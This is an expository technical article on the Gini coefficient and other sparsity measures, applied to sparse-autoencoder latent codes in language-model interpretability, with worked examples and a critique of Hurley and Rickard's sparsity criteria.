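# The Gini coefficient as a measure of sparsity in latent codes, and its limits as a measure of interpretability

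## Latent codes, sparsity and interpretability

The Gini coefficient is a statistic from economics that measures how unevenly income is shared in a population. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and comes close to 1 when one person has all of it. Neural network researchers also use it to measure how unevenly activation is spread across the units of a network's internal code. A code is sparse when a few units carry nearly all of the activation. Many researchers hope that the units of a sparse code are easier for people to understand than those of a dense one, and much research on the internals of language models is based on that hope.

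### Codes and two ways to read their sparsity

As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Such a list is a code. Each position in the list is a latent, and the number at that position is the latent's activation on that input. For a language model, one input usually means one token (a word or a fragment of a word) together with the text before it. The codes for many inputs form a table, with a row for each input and a column for each latent. Here is an invented one, small enough to check by hand:

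| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DNA sequence | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Legal clause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The first row has two active latents out of six. Per-input sparsity is how few latents carry the activation on one input. Its simplest measure is L0, the number of non-zero latents, which is 2 on every row here. The first column shows that latent 1 is active on one input out of four. Per-latent sparsity is how few inputs activate one latent. Latent 5 is equally active on every input, so its column is not sparse at all, even though every row is sparse. Latent 6 is a dead latent because no input activates it.

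Neuroscientists call the row reading population sparseness and the column reading lifetime sparseness, and they often compute both with one formula. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes it from earlier work by Vinje and Gallant:

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2 \Big/ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}$$

The $r_i$ are the responses of $n$ units to one stimulus for population sparseness, and of one unit to $n$ stimuli for lifetime sparseness. The result is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. In the table above, it is 0.86 for the first row, 1 for latent 1 and 0 for latent 5. It is undefined for latent 6, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

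A plain count of non-zero cells can conceal the difference between rows and columns. Eight of the table's 24 cells are non-zero, so the average row and the average column are both one-third active. These two averages agree in any table because they count the same cells, but the Vinje–Gallant formula can give different averages for rows and columns. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, applied the formula in both directions to 256 model units and 1,000 image patches, and reports that the two results correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes. In the extreme case where every input activated only latent 5, each row would be as sparse as possible, but no input could be distinguished from another by which latent was active.

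Dead latents can also raise the score. Removing latent 6, which is dead, from the table lowers the first row's score from 0.86 to 0.83, though no activation has changed. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) makes the general point that a code can look sparse simply because most of its units are dead, and describes a better kind of sparsity in which every unit is active for some inputs but few are active for any one input.

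### Why single neurons mix concepts

The most obvious latents to study are a network's own neurons. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and so are harder to interpret than monosemantic neurons, which respond to one coherent concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

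The leading explanation is superposition. It starts from the idea of an underlying feature, a property of the input that the network itself represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. They had also considered defining it as any function of the input, or as any concept a human would recognise. They assume that each underlying feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that a layer's activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.

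A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, there are not enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of the features it overlaps with. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, and if each feature is rarely present, two overlapping features seldom occur together and the interference stays low.

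Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network that had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These directions need not align with the axes of individual neurons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces polysemanticity to this mismatch between the axes fixed by the architecture and the directions learned in training. A neuron responds in part to every feature whose direction has a positive component along its axis.

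Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain the result with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but must otherwise guess among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This persuaded them to stop trying to build monosemantic language models and instead decompose ordinary ones after training.

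### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a wide code in which few latents are active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and turns it into a code $z$ of $N$ numbers, with $N$ usually much larger than $d$:

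$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern, and a latent's activation grows with the match between that pattern and the input. The two $b$ terms are offsets that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

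Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction that belongs to one latent, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of those directions, weighted by the activations in $z$. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations' absolute values times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The penalty is used in place of L0, which gradient-based training cannot reduce directly because a count changes only in jumps. Gao and colleagues note that the penalty pushes every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. This distortion can carry over into any sparsity measure that depends on activation sizes.

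They therefore preferred an older design, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Since $k$ fixes L0 in advance, two TopK SAEs with the same $k$ have the same L0, and their sparsity on a given input can differ only in how the activation is divided among the $k$ active units. TopK keeps the largest activations in each row of the table, which holds the activations for one input. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) instead keeps the largest activations in each column, which holds one unit's activations over a batch of inputs, so every unit is active somewhere in every batch and none goes dead.

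Dead latents can be a serious problem in wide SAEs. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when countermeasures were used. The share of dead latents also depends on the text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran an SAE with 131,000 latents over 10 million tokens of web text and found that 15% never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

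Many papers use the word "feature" both for a latent of the SAE and for what the latent is supposed to capture. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols, $\mathbf{f}_j$ for the direction of an underlying feature and $\mathbf{d}_j$ for the direction that the SAE has learned. The method relies on the premise that the $\mathbf{d}_j$ line up with the $\mathbf{f}_j$, but the loss function does not measure whether they do.

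### What makes a latent interpretable

Bricken and colleagues ask for an intelligible account of when a latent is active and a matching account of its effects on the rest of the network. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% where the activation is strong and 25% where it is barely above zero. The latent is therefore specific to Arabic script, at least when it is strongly active. It is less sensitive, because it misses some Arabic tokens, including instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fires.

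Nobody can inspect millions of latents in this way, so researchers use language models instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure, using GPT-4 to assess neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues adapted it to SAEs, and their version works as follows.

1. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
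2. For each latent they show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short explanation. One latent was active in phrases about returning, circling back and being forced to retreat, and the explanation described words for directional movement or change, often a return.
3. They give the explanation to a scoring model along with passages that the first model did not see, and the scoring model predicts where the latent is active.
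4. They compare the predictions with the recorded activations. The result is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

The last two steps come in several forms. In simulation, the original form, the scoring model predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, the model predicts only whether a passage activates the latent at all, while in fuzzing it classifies whether the correct tokens in a passage are marked. Detection and fuzzing take less compute, which makes it practical to include many passages that don't activate the latent. These passages matter because an explanation can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues recount a case from Bills and colleagues in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" earned a high score.

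A score of this kind rates the explanation as well as the latent. A poor explainer can make a clear latent look obscure, and so can the choice of passages. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on the most strongly activating passages were too narrow, while those based on passages spread evenly across all activation strengths were sometimes vague. Some latents are also easier to explain by their effects on the output than by the inputs that activate them. One latent in their study made the model more likely to output words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description.

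Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a latent can be interpretable even if its meaning doesn't fit into a sentence. A person only needs to grasp it intuitively and so be able to tell passages that activate it from passages that do not. They test this with intruder detection, in which a human or machine judge sees four passages that activate the latent at a similar strength and one that activates other latents but not this one, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. On 56 latents, scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, which is encouraging, though the human judges were the two researchers.

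### Two disputes

People who agree that a code is sparse can still disagree about how sparse it is. Activations of 9 and 1 have the same L0 as activations of 5 and 5, although one latent dominates only in the first case. Neuroscientists faced this problem long ago. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* lists several existing measures and uses kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, while *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* finds no obvious absolute standard for the degree of sparseness in the cortex. The Gini coefficient is one of several candidate measures. It ranges from 0 when all activations are equal to $1 - 1/N$ when one of $N$ latents has all the activation.

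The deeper disagreement is over whether any such measure is evidence of what latents mean. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) state the usual hope that limiting the number of active latents encourages each one to represent a specific concept. But shuffling the entries within each row of the small table above, in a different order for each row, would leave every row's L0 and Gini coefficient unchanged, because neither depends on which latent holds which activation. The shuffle would make the columns arbitrary, and a latent's meaning has to show in its column. Gao and colleagues give a related example: with unlimited latents and only one active at a time, an SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly and have no structure worth studying. A trained SAE is neither randomly shuffled nor infinitely wide, and the dispute is over whether training on real activations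 keeps it far enough from such cases for sparsity to be a useful guide to what its latents mean.

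## How the Gini coefficient is computed, and the case for it

The Gini coefficient measures per-input sparsity when applied to a row of a table of activations, and per-latent sparsity when applied to a column. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published it in 1912, building on a graph that the economist Max Lorenz had introduced in 1905 to compare distributions of wealth.

### From the Lorenz curve to a formula

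A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income earned by each fraction of a population, counting from the poorest up. If everyone earns the same, any half of the population earns half of the income, and the curve is a straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

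Take a code of four latents with activations 0, 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. The weakest quarter of the latents has none of the activation, the weakest half has 1/9 and the weakest three quarters have 4/9. Straight lines between these points divide the area under the curve into four strips of width 1/4, and their total area is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0+0}{2}+\frac{0+\frac19}{2}+\frac{\frac19+\frac49}{2}+\frac{\frac49+1}{2}\right)=\frac{19}{72}\approx 0.264$$

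The area under the diagonal is 1/2, so the area between the two lines is 17/72. The Gini coefficient is twice that area, 17/36, or about 0.472.

The same steps give a general formula. Let $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$ be the sorted activations and $\lVert c\rVert_1$ their sum. The latent in position $k$ raises the curve by its share of the total, $c_{(k)}/\lVert c\rVert_1$. Half of that share counts towards the latent's own strip, where the curve is still climbing, and all of it counts towards each of the $N-k$ strips to the right. Every strip is $1/N$ wide, so the latent adds its share times $(N-k+\frac12)/N$ to the area under the curve. Doubling the total area and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* by Hurley and Rickard (2008), the paper that made the main case for the coefficient as a sparsity measure:

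$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c\rVert_1}\left(\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}\right)$$

For the example, it gives

$$G = 1-2\left(\frac09\cdot\frac{3.5}{4}+\frac19\cdot\frac{2.5}{4}+\frac39\cdot\frac{1.5}{4}+\frac59\cdot\frac{0.5}{4}\right)\approx 0.472$$

A second formula gives the same number without any sorting. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, use it to measure how unequally an algorithm treats social groups:

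$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lvert c_i-c_j\rvert}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

The six pairs of activations in the example differ by 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 2, for a total of 17. The double sum counts every pair twice, so the coefficient is 34/72, or 0.472 again. In this form, the coefficient is half the average difference between the activations of two latents picked at random, divided by the mean activation. The double sum is easier to reason about but slow to compute. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, it requires about 17 billion differences per input, whereas sorting takes a tiny fraction of that work.

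If $k$ latents are equally active and the rest are zero, both formulas reduce to $G = 1 - k/N$, and the coefficient ranks codes of the same length exactly as L0 does. The two measures diverge when the active latents differ in strength. In the invented table above, every row has the same L0, but the coefficient is 0.738 for the Arabic input, 0.750 for the DNA sequence, 0.722 for the recipe and 0.700 for the legal clause. It is highest for the DNA sequence, where the activations are 6 and 2, and lowest for the legal clause, where they are 3 and 2.

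### The same formula in other notations

Papers often print the coefficient as a weighted sum of ranks, and the versions look less alike than they are. Sheng and colleagues sort the values from largest to smallest and divide them by their sum, so that $w_1 \ge \dots \ge w_N$ are shares that add up to 1. Their formula is then

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(N+1-2i)\,w_i$$

Position $i$ from the top is position $k = N+1-i$ from the bottom. Substituting this into Hurley and Rickard's formula turns the weight $N-k+\frac12$ into $i-\frac12$, and the rest is rearrangement. In the example, the shares 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 0 have the weights 3, 1, −1 and −3, and their weighted sum divided by 4 is again 17/36.

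Tamamitsu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Gini index and Tamura coefficient for holographic autofocusing*, sort upwards and divide each value by the mean instead of the sum. With $\tilde a_{(k)}$ for the resulting values, their formula simplifies to

$$G=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{k} k\,\tilde a_{(k)}-\frac{N+1}{N}$$

Some authors describe the Gini coefficient as giving larger weights to larger values, while Hurley and Rickard describe it as giving them smaller weights. Both descriptions are correct, because Hurley and Rickard subtract their weighted sum from 1.

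Some versions do differ in value. Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, use a scaling that amounts to multiplying the usual coefficient by $N/(N+1)$. Some economists multiply it by $N/(N-1)$ instead, so that the largest possible value is exactly 1. The difference shows when a second, identical copy of the example is added to the code:

| Version | [0, 1, 3, 5] | [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] | Largest possible value |
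|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 0.472 | 0.472 | $1-1/N$ |
| $G \times N/(N+1)$ | 0.378 | 0.420 | $(N-1)/(N+1)$ |
| $G \times N/(N-1)$ | 0.630 | 0.540 | 1 |

Only the first version is unaffected by the copying. Pastor and colleagues list the Gini index as failing a test for this property, while Hurley and Rickard prove that it passes. These results conflict only because they scale the index differently. The difference hardly matters for codes as wide as those of a modern SAE, because at 131,000 latents the three versions differ by less than 0.00002.

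### Special cases and a namesake

Hurley and Rickard write that a sparsity measure should ideally be 0 in the least sparse case and 1 in the sparsest, and that the Gini index meets this standard. The upper end is slightly wrong, since the maximum for a code of length $N$ is $1-1/N$. One of their own examples, [0, 0, 0, 0, 1], has a coefficient of 0.8.

Negative activations must be replaced by their magnitudes before the coefficient is computed. Hurley and Rickard define all their measures on magnitudes, so [−5, 0, 1, 3] counts as [5, 0, 1, 3] and has a coefficient of 0.472. Without this step, the activations add up to −1 and the difference formula gives −6.25, which has no meaning as a degree of inequality. An SAE with a ReLU never produces negative activations, but many other codes contain them. Taking magnitudes discards the sign, which matters if a latent means one thing when positive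 and another when negative.

A code in which every latent is zero has no Gini coefficient, because both formulas would divide by zero. Pastor and colleagues explain why no value assigned to the all-zero code can make measures of this type continuous there. With two latents, the coefficient is 0 if both have the same activation and 0.5 if only one is active, however small the activations are. Both cases approach the all-zero code as the activations shrink, so any value assigned to that code must differ from the coefficient in at least one of them. L0 avoids this problem by treating the all-zero code as the sparsest of all. An average Gini coefficient over many inputs, however, depends on whether the researcher drops the all-zero codes or assigns them a value.

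The Gini coefficient is also easy to confuse with the Gini impurity, which algorithms for building decision trees use to choose how to split their data. If $p_i$ is the proportion of examples at a branch that belong to class $i$, the impurity is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

Österreicher and Casquilho, in *On the Gini–Simpson Index and Its Generalisation*, write that the Gini impurity is often called the Gini–Simpson index or quadratic entropy, and that different fields have reinvented it several times. It runs in the opposite direction to the Gini coefficient, from 0 when all examples belong to one class to its maximum when the classes are equally common. The shares 0, 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 have a Gini coefficient of 0.472 and a Gini impurity of 0.568. "Gini index" can refer to either, so readers need the formula to tell which one a paper has used.

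### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard's argument for the coefficient does not depend on any particular application. They start from the intuition that a few values in a sparse list hold most of the total. They then set out six ways a measure of sparsity should behave when the list changes, and test fifteen common measures against these criteria. All fifteen meet two further conditions, that only the magnitudes of the values count and that their order does not matter. A measure that ignores order cannot detect the shuffling of latents within each row.

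The table lists each criterion for a measure $S$ that rises with sparsity. It also gives the Gini coefficient of a code made from [0, 1, 3, 5], whose own Gini coefficient is 0.472. The symbol $\Vert$ joins two lists end to end.

| Criterion | Formal statement | Example | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: taking from a larger value and giving to a smaller one lowers sparsity | $S(\dots, c_i-\alpha, \dots, c_j+\alpha, \dots) < S(c)$ if $c_i > c_j$ and $0<\alpha<\frac{c_i-c_j}{2}$ | [0, 2, 3, 4] | 0.361 |
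| Scaling: multiplying every value by the same number changes nothing | $S(\alpha c)=S(c)$ for $\alpha>0$ | [0, 2, 6, 10] | 0.472 |
| Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every value lowers sparsity | $S(c+\alpha)<S(c)$ for $\alpha>0$, unless all values are equal | [1, 2, 4, 6] | 0.327 |
| Cloning: adding identical copies of the list changes nothing | $S(c)=S(c\Vert c)=S(c\Vert c\Vert c)=\dots$ | [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] | 0.472 |
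| Bill Gates: making one value ever larger raises sparsity | For each $i$ there is a $\beta>0$ such that $S(\dots, c_i+\beta+\alpha, \dots) > S(\dots, c_i+\beta, \dots)$ for all $\alpha>0$ | [0, 1, 3, 20] | 0.646 |
| Babies: adding a zero raises sparsity | $S(c\Vert 0)>S(c)$ | [0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5] | 0.648 |

The limit on $\alpha$ in the Robin Hood criterion stops the transfer before the richer value becomes the poorer one. The Bill Gates criterion includes $\beta$ because a small value has to overtake the others before its growth makes the list less equal. Changing the 0 in the example to 1 gives [1, 1, 3, 5] and lowers the coefficient to 0.350, but changing it to 20 raises the coefficient to 0.509. The formal statement of the Bill Gates criterion omits the case where one latent already has all the activation. Raising that latent further only rescales the code, so the Scaling criterion requires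 the code's sparsity to stay the same.

The criteria use the vocabulary of wealth because the first four come from economics. Hurley and Rickard trace them to the economist Hugh Dalton, who set out principles for measuring income inequality in 1920, eight years after Gini introduced his coefficient. Robin Hood is Dalton's first law and Rising Tide his third. Scaling is a revision of his second, because Dalton had proposed that multiplying all incomes by a constant should lower inequality, and later writers preferred a measure that it leaves unchanged. Cloning is his fourth, which Hurley and Rickard call somewhat controversial. The last two criteria come from signal processing, in a 2004 paper by Rickard and Fallon on the Gini index of speech.

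### Why the coefficient passes, and how far the criteria overlap

Most of the proofs take only a line or two with the difference formula, which divides the sum of all pairwise differences by $2N$ times the total.

- Scaling multiplies the differences and the total by the same number, which cancels out.
- Rising Tide leaves every difference as it was and increases the total, so the coefficient falls.
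- With $M$ copies of the list, the sum of differences grows by a factor of $M^2$, while $N$ and the total each grow by a factor of $M$. The result is unchanged.
- An added zero changes the coefficient from $G$ to $(NG+1)/(N+1)$, which is larger because $G$ is below 1. For the example, one zero gives 0.578 and two give 0.648.

Robin Hood takes more work because the transfer can change the order of the values. If the order stays the same, moving an amount $\alpha$ from the value in position $i$ to the value in position $j$ lowers the coefficient by

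$$\frac{2\alpha(i-j)}{N\lVert c\rVert_1}$$

In the example, an amount of 1 moves from the value in position 4 to the value in position 2, and the Gini coefficient falls by $2\times1\times2/(4\times9)=0.111$, from 0.472 to 0.361. When the transfer does reorder the list, Hurley and Rickard match each value's old position with its new one and show that the fall is still a sum of positive terms. The size of the fall depends on the gap in rank between the two values, not directly on how much larger one is than the other.

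The Bill Gates criterion needs no separate proof, because Hurley and Rickard show that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies it. The argument applies Robin Hood in reverse. Moving a tenth of each smaller value in [0, 1, 3, 5] to the largest gives [0, 0.9, 2.7, 5.4], which must be sparser because each transfer goes from a smaller value to a larger one. Dividing everything by 0.9, which by Scaling does not affect sparsity, gives [0, 1, 3, 6]. This is the original list with its largest value increased by 1, and the coefficient has risen from 0.472 to 0.500. A different fraction gives a different increase, so any increase in the largest value raises sparsity. For a smaller value, adding $\beta$ first makes it the largest, and the same argument then applies.

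They also show that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies. Start with a list of $N$ values, for instance [1, 3], and make $N+1$ copies, which by Cloning has no effect on sparsity:

$$[1,3,\;1,3,\;1,3]$$

Now dismantle the last copy and share out its values among the others, with its 1 going in equal parts to the other 1s and its 3 to the other 3s. Each step takes from a value and gives to one at least as large, so sparsity rises:

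$$[1.5,4.5,\;1.5,4.5,\;0,0]$$

Multiplying by $N/(N+1)$, here 2/3, restores the original values and gives [1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0]. This is two copies of [1, 3, 0], so by Cloning it is as sparse as [1, 3, 0]. Adding a zero to [1, 3] therefore makes it sparser, and its Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

The overlap goes further than these two theorems. Pastor and colleagues start from five axioms, which are Robin Hood, Scaling, Cloning, that the order of the values does not matter, and that small changes in the values have small effects. From these they derive Hurley and Rickard's other three criteria, including Rising Tide. Rising Tide follows because adding the same amount to every value, then scaling the list back to its original total, moves each value the same fraction of the way towards the mean. This is a transfer from values above the mean to values below it, as in Robin Hood.

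Passing all six criteria is therefore less demanding than it sounds, because a measure that meets the two background conditions and passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning will also pass the rest. This overlap also shows that the preprint's results contain a mistake. They list the ratio $\ell^2/\ell^1$ (the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the sum) as passing Robin Hood and Scaling but failing Rising Tide, which is impossible. When [1, 3, 5] becomes [1.5, 3.5, 5.5], the ratio falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as Rising Tide requires.

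### What changed between preprint and journal

The preprint of *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* concludes that the Gini index is the only one of the fifteen measures to satisfy all six criteria. The journal version is less exclusive. In its abstract, Hurley and Rickard (2009) name two measures that satisfy all six, the Gini index and the pq-mean, a ratio of two kinds of average with a minus sign in front:

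$$-\left(\frac1N\sum_j c_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}\Bigg/\left(\frac1N\sum_j c_j^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}\qquad p\le 1,\; q>1$$

With $p=1$ and $q=2$, the pq-mean is the ordinary mean divided by the root mean square, made negative so that it rises with sparsity. It is −0.761 for [0, 1, 3, 5] and −0.836 for the more equal [0, 2, 3, 4]. According to Pastor and colleagues, the journal version's acknowledgements credit anonymous reviewers with suggesting the pq-mean, which would explain why the preprint lacks it. Tamamitsu and colleagues also report that both the pq-mean and the Gini coefficient have all six properties. Sheng and colleagues report the same of the PQ Index, which is the pq-mean plus 1, and prove that with $p=1$ and $q=2$ it never exceeds the Gini coefficient. For [0, 1, 3, 5], the PQ Index is 0.239 and the Gini coefficient is 0.472. The argument that the Gini coefficient is the only measure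 with all six properties is therefore out of date.

Two of the preprint's worked examples also contain misprints that could mislead anyone who uses them to test a program. The example for Cloning compares [0, 1, 3, 5] with [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], which is missing a 3 and a 5 and so is not two copies of the list. The misprinted list has a Gini coefficient of 0.567, so the coefficient would fail the criterion if the example were right. The example for Rising Tide reverses the inequality, presenting [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] as sparser than [1, 3, 5]. Their coefficients are 0.254 and 0.296 respectively, which agrees with the formal definition.

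The faulty Cloning example matters a little more because the preprint's appendix also uses it as its evidence that other measures fail. One of these, the Hoyer measure (a rescaled norm ratio), does fail when the example is corrected. Its value falls from 0.479 for [0, 1, 3, 5] to 0.370 for two true copies of that vector.

### What the criteria leave open

In the preprint, Cloning is the criterion that separates the Gini coefficient from its nearest rival, the Hoyer measure. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is arguable for some applications, and that the Hoyer measure also satisfies all the criteria when the number of values is fixed. They argue for Cloning on the grounds that a measure of sparsity should settle to a stable value as more values are drawn from one distribution, and that a measure that changes when the list is duplicated may drift. They tested this with lists of increasing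 length drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5. The Gini coefficient, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis settled, while the other twelve measures did not. Two of the three measures that settled fail Cloning, which weakens the test's support for it, although Hurley and Rickard point out that the Hoyer measure almost satisfies it when the list is long.

Whether Cloning is desirable depends on whether sparsity is a proportion or an amount. Pastor and colleagues treat it as a proportion, so they consider (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) equally compressible because each needs half of its entries for an exact representation. But a person who wants to understand what a code represents must examine one active latent in the first case and two in the second. The choice between the two matters only when comparing SAEs of different widths, because the number of latents in a single SAE is fixed. For example,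 the Gini coefficient is the same for 10 equally active latents out of 1,000 as for 20 out of 2,000.

Babies conflicts with another of Hurley and Rickard's wishes, that every code with a single active latent should have the value 1. If adding a zero always raises sparsity, then [0, 0, 1] must be sparser than [0, 1], and [0, 0, 0, 1] sparser still, so they can't all have the same value. The Gini coefficient satisfies Babies in full, so its upper limit has to vary with code length, as $1-1/N$ does. A measure that gives 1 to every code with a single active latent, such as the Hoyer measure, can satisfy Babies only if those codes are exempt.

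A broader limitation is that the criteria often do not determine which of two codes is sparser. If one code's Lorenz curve lies below another's, a series of transfers and a rescaling will turn the first code into the second, and every measure that satisfies the criteria must rank them the same way. If the curves cross, measures that satisfy all six can disagree. Compare these two codes:

| Code | Non-zero latents | Gini | PQ Index ($p=1$, $q=2$) |
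|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 2 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| [1, 1, 1, 8] | 4 | 0.477 | 0.328 |

The first code is sparser under both the Gini coefficient and L0, but the second is sparser under the PQ Index because one of its latents has a dominance of 73%. None of the six criteria favours either answer, so the choice depends on whether it matters more that many latents are inactive or that one latent outweighs the rest.

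Tamamitsu and colleagues found that such differences can determine whether a method works. To focus holographic microscope images automatically, their program reconstructed the image at distances from 600 to 1,200 micrometres, measured how sparse the edges were at each, and chose the distance with the sparsest edges. They compared the Gini coefficient with the Tamura coefficient, which always ranks images in the same order as the pq-mean with $p=1$ and $q=2$ and so also satisfies all six criteria. The two performed almost identically for dense breast tissue. For a single parasite cyst on an empty background, both found the focus when the program examined a square 28 micrometres wide around the cyst. In the unprocessed hologram, the Gini coefficient failed with squares 45 and 140 micrometres wide, where the Tamura coefficient still succeeded, and both failed at 190 micrometres.

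They explain that the Gini coefficient weights a pixel by its rank, while the Tamura coefficient weights it by its value. In the smallest square, pixels with between 20% and 100% of the maximum value had rank weights of roughly 0.8 to 1. In the 140-micrometre square, thousands of faint background pixels filled the lower ranks, so the same bright pixels had weights between 0.99 and 1. Differences among the bright pixels then barely affected the Gini coefficient, and background noise affected it relatively more. The comparison applies only partly to SAEs, because an inactive latent is exactly zero and adds no noise.

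The coefficient has had more success elsewhere in signal processing. *Gini Index as Sparsity Measure for Signal Reconstruction from Compressive Samples* (2011) reports using it to reconstruct signals and images from few measurements, though Pastor and colleagues remark that a stochastic algorithm based on the Gini index for this kind of problem tends to be unstable. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) describes the coefficient as a standard in numerous scientific domains but claims better results for its own new measure. These tests measure how well the coefficient guides signal recovery and do not involve anyone interpreting the values it summarises.

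The analogy with income is also harder to apply to latent codes because latents have no common unit unless the designer of the SAE imposes one. Incomes can all be expressed in the same currency, so a transfer from one person to another has a clear meaning. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction, so doubling the activation and halving the length of the direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If this is done to the third latent of [0, 1, 3, 5], the code becomes [0, 1, 6, 5] and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.472 to 0.458, although L0 and the SAE's behavior stay the same. The Scaling criterion does not prevent this because it applies only when every latent changes by the same factor. Gini coefficients from two SAEs are therefore comparable only if both SAEs fix the lengths of their decoder directions in the same way, or if the researcher first multiplies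 each activation by the length of its direction.

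## The case for counts, norm ratios, kurtosis and entropy

The Gini coefficient has many rivals, and most of them are still in use. Three codes of eight latents bring out the differences:

$$\begin{aligned}A&=[1,\,1,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0]\\ B&=[10,\,1,\,1,\,1,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0]\\ C&=[10,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1]\end{aligned}$$

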